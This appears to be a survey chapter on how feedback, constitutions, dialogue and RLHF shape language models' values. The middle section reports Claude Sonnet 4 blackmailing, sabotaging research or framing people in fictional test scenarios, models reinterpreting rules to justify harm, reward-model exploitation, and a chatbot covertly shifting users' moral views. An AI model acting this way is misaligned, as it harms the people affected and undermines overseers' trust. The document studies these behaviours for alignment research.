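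The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model even then, to read the situation and the bad response, write out the edits, and then write the good response. Its responses tended to be morally acceptable but generic, with little connection to the situation, so the researchers added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded responses for fitting the situation. On one dataset, this raised the human rating for improved alignment with human values from 3.80 to 4.85 on a seven-point scale. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, scored 4.20.

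With this method, a person can step in halfway through the chain of edits and change a single word, which is enough to make the model complete the rest differently. However, the model learned from edits that an algorithm produced by comparing finished texts, so those edits may not resemble a person's in content or order.

Liu and colleagues also asked the raters about their politics and found that those closer to the Republican end of a seven-point scale gave lower scores, by 0.12–0.16 points per step. The difference from one end of the scale to the other was roughly 0.7 to 1 point, nearly as large as the gain from reinforcement learning.

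Written comments are closer to how people normally correct each other. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used just 100 written comments to train GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, a model wrote a summary, a researcher commented on what to improve, and the model used the comment to produce 20 revisions. The researchers turned the comment and the revisions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and kept the revision whose numbers were closest to the comment's. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

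Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by people 51% of the time. Fine-tuning on the uncorrected first drafts gave 44%, so the comments helped, although with 100 test posts the margin of error was about five points on each figure. At least one point from the comment appeared in 72% of the revisions, compared with 15% when the model revised its summary without seeing the comment.

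The method needs a model that can already act on criticism. When the researchers asked GPT-3 models to remove specified offensive words from a sentence, the largest succeeded 38.5% of the time, the next largest 8.7% and the smallest 1%. Current models handle such requests easily, so this is mostly no longer an obstacle.

*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a 2023 paper by the same group, describes a larger version with about 5,000 comments. Picking the revision closest in meaning to the comment had worked when the researchers wrote the comments themselves, because their comments tended to describe the improved text. It failed on more varied comments from hired annotators, so the researchers had a language model judge which revision best followed the comment. The main drawback they named is that a person has to write a comment for every answer to be improved. A model can write the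 comments instead. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model critiques its own answers and revises them to fit principles that people have written.

In the final training step of these early methods, the model learns to imitate the revised answer without seeing the critique that led to it. A critique that an answer on immigration ignored overstretched clinics might produce a revision that mentions clinics but also takes a more cautious position and is shorter. Training would reinforce all three changes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes later methods that include the critique in training so that the model can learn which critiques call for which changes.

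### Users' follow-up messages

Far more people reply to chatbots than write critiques for developers. Millions of users complain, rephrase the question or ask for something shorter, and a model can usually improve its answer once it has read the reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make that improvement last. The method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from output it produced under more favourable conditions, in this case after seeing the user's reply.

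The training data consist of a conversation x, the answer y and the user's next message o. The procedure goes back over the answer word by word and computes each word's probability twice. The first time, the model sees only what it had seen when it answered. The second time, the user's later message is added to its prompt as guidance. The signal for the i-th word is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$A_i=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,o,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}{p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}$$

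A word gets a positive value if it looks better in light of the user's message, and training then makes it more probable. Training makes words with negative values less probable. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet, requests a YES or NO answer, and complains after getting a full sentence. The complaint gives negative values to the extra words but not to "YES".

Suppose the chatbot in the immigration example wrote that closing the gates would be a "mistake", and the user replied that the town's clinics were full. Say the model originally gave "mistake" a probability of 0.40, and gives it 0.10 once it can see the reply. The signal is then

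$$A=\ln\frac{0.10}{0.40}\approx-1.39$$

Training lowers the probability of "mistake" at that point in the answer, even when no user has objected. If the reply had been an unrelated question, the word's probability would have been about the same with or without it, and the training signal would have been close to zero. Over many words and conversations, training moves the model that hasn't seen the reply towards the one that has, by reducing the KL divergence between their distributions.

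The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT models. The conversations came from a subset already filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision, and yielded about 50,000 replies for training. The table gives the models' scores before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
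|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, SFT version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, DPO version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. IFEval tests whether the model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. Most of the gains are small, except for Qwen3-4B's large gain on AlpacaEval. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen WildChat conversations, the gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval shrank by about half, and its score on maths and coding fell slightly.

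Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the logged answers, did much worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of the answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Self-distillation can learn from a bad answer because it can lower the probability of words as well as raise it.

These benchmarks show that training on users' replies can make a model follow instructions better and be somewhat better liked, but none of them measures moral or political views. Nobody checked whether the training also changed the model's stance on immigration, for example.

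Kleine Buening and colleagues' method could make an answer that the model gave under pressure from one user its default for all users. The method trains the model on its own reaction to the user's message, including any tendency to give way, and models gave way easily to bare objections in Kim and Khashabi's experiment. The prompts differ, because Kleine Buening and colleagues present the reply as guidance rather than as a rebuttal, and the size of the risk is unknown. But their own analysis supports the concern, showing that under idealised assumptions the method maximises the hidden preferences of whoever is replying.

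The method also works quickly. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model's behavior soon reversed too. Such speed is desirable in a personal assistant with its own copy of the weights, but in a shared model it would help anyone trying to steer the model on purpose. The researchers warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from hostile feedback.

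### Which corrections should reach everyone

Three users might object to the same answer about immigration. One says its figures are out of date, another wants it in three sentences, and the third thinks it undervalues national identity. The first objection, if correct, should change the answer for everyone, while the second is a matter of taste. The third expresses a contested value, and other users would object just as strongly to an answer that satisfied it. A training method that uses only the complaint and the answer the user liked better can make any of these changes for everyone.

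Researchers noticed this problem of scope first with instructions about style. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, used the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which a model may wrongly apply to messages to friends. Their remedy turns one sentence of feedback into three sets of prompts. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, the first set contains requests for Python code. The second contains prompts that look related but aren't covered, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The third contains unrelated ones, such as when the Haitian revolution began. Training then minimises a combined loss:

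$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\text{covered})+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\text{unrelated})+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\text{related but not covered})$$

The first term trains the model to prefer answers that follow the feedback. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train it to keep giving its original answers where the feedback doesn't apply. Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, the method reduced overgeneralisation by 30%, and the model followed the feedback about as well. However, the method assumes that someone has stated the rule and that the wording makes clear where it applies, and ordinary complaints rarely meet either condition.

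More recent work sorts ordinary replies before training on them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have the model split each reply into separate comments and put each comment into one of three classes. Let V(x) be the set of answers that fully satisfy the original request x, and V(x; c) those that also satisfy the comment c. Then:

$$\text{Fix: }V(x;c)=V(x)\qquad\qquad\text{Spec: }\varnothing\neq V(x;c)\subsetneq V(x)$$

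A comment is a Fix if it concerns something every satisfactory answer needed, such as a correct fact or a length limit in the original request. A Spec adds an optional refinement, such as explaining the idea with a kitchen analogy. All other comments are Null, including unclear remarks, contradictory demands and new requests. Only a Fix justifies changing what the model does by default. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classed 19.4% of comments as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null.

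Null comments teach the model nothing, but fixes and specs each train a separate set of added weights. Fixes train a generalist through a version of self-distillation, and this generalist writes the first answer. Specs train a specialist, which takes the request and the answer and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement.

On a benchmark with simulated feedback, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. Self-distillation on whole replies reached 49.6, while SFT and DPO ended slightly below the starting point. Keeping the classes apart helped, since the score of a second model, Ministral3-14B, fell from 53.2 to 51.1 when the researchers sent both Fixes and Specs through its generalist. The gains were smaller with real feedback, partly because real users are less clear. They gave fully usable feedback on 50.4% of tasks, compared with 97.0% for simulated users.

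When corrections concern values, the difficult step is sorting them. People disagree about whether a satisfactory answer on immigration must mention national identity, but the model's sorting has to settle this. Classing an objection as a Fix makes one side's view everyone's default, while classing it as Null gives the user no influence. Even a Spec, which seems the safest class, may apply the refinement to people who disagree with it, because the specialist has no information about who is asking. Li and colleagues tested general quality and instruction-following, so their results don't show how the system would sort political objections.

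Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model decide whether each piece of real feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same thing. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone. In a typical case that it classified as not applying, a user asked for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentioned that it should be vegan. One human annotator checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%. This agreement is encouraging for requests like recipes, but a different annotator might disagree when the feedback concerns a contested value.

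Don-Yehiya and colleagues' main result is that users' feedback helps a model revise its answers, but that another model acting as judge often misses the improvement. Earlier work had found that answers revised with feedback were no better than answers revised without it. With real feedback, a large model fixed the problem the user had raised in 89% of cases, against 70% without it, and a small model in 53% against 26%. Yet when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The figures for real conversations are rough, because human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a problem had been fixed. A similar pattern appeared for the large model when the researchers planted known errors in answers, with the judge choosing the corrected version only 54.6% of the time.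 A developer who uses a model to filter feedback may therefore discard the most useful corrections.

Users can mislead a model by being polite, too. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated very small models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased the user. On customer-service tasks where the user couldn't see whether the job had been done, 80% of the training examples were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. In an online shopping task, a system that counted polite resignation as approval caused three of five models to collapse. A stricter version, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five close to the best achievable performance for two weeks. Performance then declined, apparently because the stricter version let through too few training examples.

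When someone thanks a chatbot for its advice on a moral question, there is usually no record of a right outcome to check the advice against, as there was in the shopping and customer-service tasks. The person may be thanking it only because the answer agreed with them.

### What else changes

Even a correction that everyone accepts can alter answers on other subjects. The generalization that let 80 examples cover dozens of unfamiliar questions in 2021 can also have unwanted effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. The answers leaned either right or left, but they were dry and factually defensible and named no parties or politicians. Training on the right-leaning set moved the model's answers to the right on most other subjects tested, including criminal justice and the environment,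 and the left-leaning set moved them to the left. The effect also appeared with more ordinary material, such as 50 questions about workplace policy, and mixing in neutral data did not remove it.

Some answers became extreme after training. On prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, a judge scored the original model 0.09 out of 1 for extremity and the model trained on right-leaning economics 0.28. But the same training also raised the score on hard-left prompts, from 0.11 to 0.31, so part of the change may be a general loss of restraint rather than a shift in ideology.

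Placing five of the training examples in the prompt moved the original model in the same direction as fine-tuning, but less far. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning made four passes over the full dataset. Still, the result suggests that a developer can quickly check which way other answers lean by putting a few examples in a prompt before fine-tuning on them.

The direction in which fine-tuning shifts a model's views can be hard to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one model trained to favour coastal teams and another trained to favour southern ones. The researchers expected each to take on its region's politics. Both models gave noticeably different political answers from the original, but they resembled each other and leaned neither liberal nor conservative. They were also somewhat less coherent.

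Training a model to express a clearly desirable value also has side effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied 15 values. Most were desirable, such as empathy, honesty and fairness, but a few, such as deception, were included for comparison. They took four public datasets of paired answers and had a model list the values each answer expressed. For each value, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and always marked that answer as the better one. They then used DPO to train eight open-weight models on each set.

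Training a model to express one value also led it to express related ones. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, those trained for empathy expressed understanding, and those trained for justice expressed fairness. More surprisingly, training for any of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and validating towards the user. The model trained for open-mindedness expressed the most empathy and emotion in one model family, while the one trained for humour sometimes claimed to have a physical body. A developer who wants only a more open-minded model could get one that is also more likely to tell people they are right.

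The training also affected safety. On 500 harmful requests, models trained for empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more often than before. Models trained for creativity refused less often, and their refusal rate fell more than that of models trained for violence or deception. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change in safety.

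These effects came from training combined with an instruction to express the value. Training alone did little in models that had already been through a developer's usual fine-tuning. One Mistral model expressed the target value in 2.8% of its answers with neither, 4.5% with training alone, 42.9% with the instruction alone and 48.8% with both. The instruction may therefore account for much of the extra validation. The researchers measured validating language but did not test whether the models gave up their positions when a user objected.

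Arora and colleagues suspect that ordinary training on the same public datasets has similar effects, because the values are already in the answers. This is uncertain for empathy. By their own count, when only one of two answers expressed it, that answer was rated worse in the original datasets slightly more often than better (35,352 times against 31,157).

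## Guided dialogue as a way to form and state values

Example answers can teach a model more than anyone intended, and a longer exchange can also supply the reasons behind those answers. Guided dialogue is a conversation deliberately led towards a considered position, and the term covers two different practices. A person may guide a model by questioning its answers and explaining what it should value and why. A model may also guide a person by asking questions that help them decide what they value, so that their answers can serve as a standard for judging a machine's behaviour.

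### Explaining values to a model

Anthropic tries to shape the character of its Claude models largely through explanation. In *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, an interview with Valentine (2026), Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads this work, described it as mostly teaching models "what it is to be good". In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, a long document setting out the values it wants Claude to have. The previous version was a list of separate principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write mainly for Claude and try to give reasons for what they ask.

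They keep a few absolute prohibitions, such as never giving substantial help with a biological weapon, but otherwise they prefer judgment to rules, partly because of how training on a rule can generalise. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when that does the person no good, the model may also learn that it is the kind of thing that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people, and behave that way elsewhere.

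Askell and Carlsmith also think imposed values are likely to be brittle, and values Claude has examined and endorsed should hold up better under pressure. They hope Claude can reach a kind of reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by adjusting their principles and particular judgments until they fit together. For Claude, this would mean endorsing the document's core values after careful reflection. They invite Claude to challenge anything in the document and want to hear where it disagrees. But they don't want Claude's support for human oversight to depend on whether it accepts their arguments, because training may leave it with worse values than they intended.

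Conversation with Claude has one documented role in this process, which is in drafting the constitution. Several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases wrote first versions of the text. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude then uses the finished document to produce training material: texts that teach its contents, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. One model's comment on a draft can therefore affect a later model's weights if the human authors act on it.

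Readers cannot tell from the constitution's acknowledgements which passages the models drafted or which of their objections led to changes. Anthropic's list of training material does not include conversations between its staff and Claude, though the company does not present the list as complete. Claude's agreement is hard to interpret. Anthropic has trained its models on earlier constitutions since 2023, so a model that approves of the new one may have found the reasons good or may just have learned to approve.

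### Do reasons generalise better than answers?

The case for explaining values includes a testable prediction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a failure in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model carried out tasks by itself in fictional scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average.

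The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This cut the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction that told the assistant, among other things, to think carefully about its role and acknowledge uncertainty, and they deleted the instruction before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets, but in the new set it reasoned more about its values. Training on the best version of the new transcripts cut the rate to about 3%.

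All these transcripts resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues then built a dataset that did not, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice:

1. The researchers split the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, they generated scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it.
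5. Claude answered, under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the exchange next to the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts resembling the test, and brought the rate down to about 1%. Without the final rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

Explaining reasons may not account for all of the drop from 15% to 3%. The best instruction also told the assistant to be transparent, respect established rules and leave final decisions to people, so the model may have learned those attitudes from the new transcripts along with a habit of explaining. The tests also measured conduct in invented emergencies, so they do not show whether explaining a position on immigration, for example, would carry over to related political questions.

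Chat was a poor format for teaching models what the constitution contains. When the researchers converted documents about it into questions and answers, models trained on the converted version remembered less than models trained on the documents. The researchers suspect that models usually learn facts from documents, and learn from chat mainly how to use them. Trained models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". A developer who tests a model's stated values with only one of these wordings could overestimate how fully the model has adopted them.

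In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test, in which the example answers stayed the same and only the explanation varied. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents explaining why it had certain tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then learned from the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy taught about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy taught about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The experiment shows that reasons steer what a model learns from examples, but since neither explanation was truer than the other, bad reasons might steer it just as well.

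The same researchers compared three versions of a document containing five safety rules. One gave only the rules, one added explanations, and one added detailed subrules of about the same length. Both additions improved behaviour in scenarios like the blackmail test, but explanations did more than subrules to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. In one Qwen model, the rate of such misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. The two studies share several researchers at Anthropic, so neither is an independent check on the other.

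### A model that helps a person state their values

Blair, Larson and Law (2025) reversed the roles in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* by having the system interview the person. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), asks one person about one value and uses the conversation as a reward model for that person alone. In their main example, the value is respect, and the person judges a computer-controlled character that picks apples on a six-by-six grid. Four characters each own a quarter of the grid. The character being judged earns rewards for apples but not for collecting rubbish, and it can enter its neighbours' orchards.

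The interview works like this:

1. **Varied examples.** The system sorts recorded sequences of moves into groups of similar ones and picks the most typical sequence from each group.
2. **Critique.** For each sequence, the person writes one to three sentences on whether the character acted respectfully, and why.
3. **Reflection.** A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, give an example in which the system guesses that staying in one's own orchard matters, then asks about picking up rubbish and stealing apples. The person replies, and can judge the first examples again if their view has changed.
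4. **Hard cases.** The language model judges new sequences with the whole conversation in its context, and the system asks the person about the one it is least sure of.
5. **Reward.** The model then labels any further behaviour as respectful or disrespectful on the person's behalf.

For step 4, the system calculates the uncertainty of each sequence τ from the probabilities that the model gives to the two labels:

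$$U(\tau)=1-\left|\,p(\text{respectful}\mid\tau)-p(\text{disrespectful}\mid\tau)\,\right|$$

The uncertainty is 0.90 if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, but only 0.10 if they are 0.95 and 0.05. In the second case, a question about that sequence would give the system little new information. The person's explanations stay in the context, so the language model's weights never change.

The researchers tested the system on 30 people from the University of Waterloo in Canada. Twenty-one defined respect in the apple game, and nine decided what a self-driving car should do when every option might harm someone. After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 of them to check the system's predictions. They compared the system with a version that collected critiques but skipped the reflection, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labels per person.

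| Method | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Same approach without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. For the car, the table gives the scores of networks that received a numerical description of each dilemma. Networks given images scored 67% with one person's labels and 77% with everyone's.

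Reflection helped in both studies, although nine people is a very small sample. Pooling everyone's labels failed for respect because people meant different things by it. The researchers identified 12 features that participants used, but only one pair of participants relied on the same set. One person cared only about whether characters stayed in their own quarter, while three others used seven features each. People agreed more about the car, where eight of the nine wanted to minimise casualties. In that case, the networks trained on labels did much better than the dialogue.

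IRDA needed only four examples per person for respect and six for the car, but it did not save time. The dialogues averaged about 16 minutes for respect and 18 for the car, while labelling all 50 scenarios took 14 and 12. At that pace a person could provide 30 labels in seven or eight minutes, though people who had not already thought the subject through might be slower. The system ran on GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably make better use of the same conversation.

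### What dialogue adds and what it costs

Blair and colleagues base their case for dialogue on the psychological finding that people often form a preference about an unfamiliar question only as they think about it. For example, few people have considered what respect requires of an apple-picking robot. A quick rating records a person's first reaction, while asking for reasons gives them a chance to notice something they had missed. In interviews, several participants said they started with a simple rule about boundaries and ended with a more detailed view.

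Dialogue also produces reasons that other people can inspect. Two participants might call the same behaviour disrespectful, one because the character took a neighbour's apple and the other because it left rubbish behind. Their ratings would be identical, so a model trained on them would have to infer the rule behind them. In a dialogue, each person can read the rule the system has inferred and correct it. Publishing a constitution has a similar advantage, because outsiders can dispute the reason for a rule as well as the rule.

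However, the interviews also showed that the system's suggestions had shaped people's definitions, so whoever designs the guide has some influence over the values it records. The suggestions may also have raised the accuracy figures, because participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue. If the system had just convinced someone that rubbish matters, that person's labels would be easier for it to predict. The study had no group that labelled first and talked afterwards, so some of the apparent gain from reflection may be the effect of steering.

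Some judgments are also hard to explain. One participant settled several of the car dilemmas by "first instinct". A method that depends on explanations will probably work best for articulate people.

Guided dialogue also takes time. At 17 minutes each, a thousand people would spend more than 280 hours defining a single value. The discussions behind Claude's constitution involved far fewer people. Askell wrote most of the text, and the acknowledgements list 17 outside commenters, including a bishop and a priest, along with more than 30 Anthropic staff. A critique in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that Anthropic overstates the document's legitimacy and understates where the power to shape the model lies. Outsiders can object to the published reasons, but the company decides whether to act on their objections.

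### How chatbots change people's moral judgments

A chatbot that argues for a view can have a much stronger effect than one that suggests features to consider. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and the other from what produces the most well-being overall (utilitarianism).

In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged them all alone once more. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would bring a large benefit, so the two moral approaches conflict. In the other ten the benefit was smaller, and both approaches reject the harm. From the share of harmful actions a person rejects in each set, a standard method called process dissociation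 estimates how utilitarian (U) and how deontological (D) their judgments are:

$$U=P(\text{reject}\mid\text{small benefit})-P(\text{reject}\mid\text{large benefit})$$

$$D=\frac{P(\text{reject}\mid\text{large benefit})}{1-U}$$

Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms that bring a small benefit and four of the ten that bring a large one has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8. Separate scores matter because a person can become more utilitarian without caring less about rules.

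The two groups started with similar scores. Right after the conversations, those who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than the other group, and those who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on U. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The gap in D had shrunk by about two fifths, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. Participants also saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers without changing their general outlook.

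A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Each chatbot again moved people towards its own approach, by 0.77 standard deviations on D and 0.67 on U. Participants then imagined their local government introducing 11 policies and rated each one. The deontological chatbot had not discussed politics, but the rise in D that it caused was associated with less support for nearly all the policies, including abortion rights, mandatory vaccination and gun restrictions. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. These policy results come from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular attitude but cannot prove that the shift in moral outlook caused the shift in policy views. The experiment also had no follow-up to show whether either shift lasted.

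Much shorter conversations may be enough. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale of immorality. Participants discussed four of the misdeeds with a chatbot for five minutes each. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency if the person had rated the misdeed above five and for strictness if below. For the other four misdeeds, participants chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

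When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. The further shift during those two weeks was not statistically significant in either case. Ratings of misdeeds that participants had not discussed barely changed.

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. The average for the undiscussed misdeeds could hide such a drift, because high ratings moving down would cancel out low ratings moving up. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. But the comparison conversations were not about the misdeeds, so talking about a misdeed may in itself account for part of the effect. Participants rated the persuasive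 chatbot as no more convincing than the neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them.

### When the corrector's values move

None of these participants was correcting a model, but someone who corrects one through conversation also reads its arguments and replies to them. Suppose we place views on immigration on a scale from 0 (closed borders) to 10 (open borders). The user who objects that the town's clinics are full starts at 3, and the chatbot's answer is at 7. The chatbot's arguments move the user to 5, and the user then writes a replacement answer at 5. A developer who trains on that answer will see a correction of two points, although the user first wanted one of four. If this happens with many users, the developer will underestimate how far the model's original answers were from its users' initial views.

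The user's change of mind may be an improvement. They may have learned something about how immigrants help to staff clinics, and that kind of reflection is one of the main reasons to use dialogue. Or they may have given in to a fluent and patient opponent, and readers can seldom tell which from the transcript alone. People who discuss values with models for work have far more exposure than the participants in either experiment, and neither experiment followed anyone for more than two weeks after the conversations.

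Developers could measure a guide's effect on correctors by asking them to write down their position before they see the model's answer, right after the exchange, and again some weeks later. They could also randomly assign correctors to guides that argue opposite sides. If the corrections differ between the two groups, they partly reflect the guides' values. Comparing each person's earlier and later positions would show how far the guide moved them.

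## How reinforcement learning from human feedback differs from correction in words

Someone who corrects a model in dialogue can explain their objection, but a rater in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually just picks one of two answers. Many thousands of these choices can still change what the model says about a topic such as immigration, even though no rater tells it what to say.

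### From choices to weights

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company used RLHF to train InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers to customers' prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Then came four further steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. Contractors rank the answers, which gives a comparison for every pair.
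3. OpenAI trains a reward model to predict which answer in a pair the contractors would prefer.
4. OpenAI trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

For the third step, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference between two scores into a probability:

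$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives an answer. If two answers have the same score, a rater is equally likely to choose either. If one answer scores a point higher, the probability that a rater chooses it is 0.73, and if it scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters split 73 to 27 over a pair, the fitted scores will differ by about one point, but they won't show who disagreed or why.

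The fourth step uses an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores only approximate what people want. Training against them improves answers at first, but eventually leads to what *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) calls over-optimization, where the model exploits the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, measured by KL divergence:

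$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}\big)$$

The symbol π stands for the model in training, π_ref for a frozen copy from before this stage, and β for the size of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a number that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model favours a pause in immigration in 40% of its answers and opposes one in the other 60%, and the reward model scores every answer in favour one point higher. The share in favour rises to 52% if β is 2 and to 83% if β is 0.5.

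Because the formula multiplies the original model's probabilities, no reward can raise the probability of an answer that the model would never write. In practice, raters also seldom get to compare answers that the model is unlikely to produce. Someone who writes an example answer can supply one that the model would rarely or never write.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the need for a reward model by solving the last formula for the reward:

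$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

When we put this into the Bradley–Terry formula for two answers to the same prompt, the Z(x) terms cancel. The resulting loss depends only on the language model and its frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

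Training reduces the loss by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against their starting probabilities. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the frozen copy of the model. It compares the two answers' average log-probability per word, and its training signal fades once the chosen answer's average exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin.

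### When a model acquires its stated values

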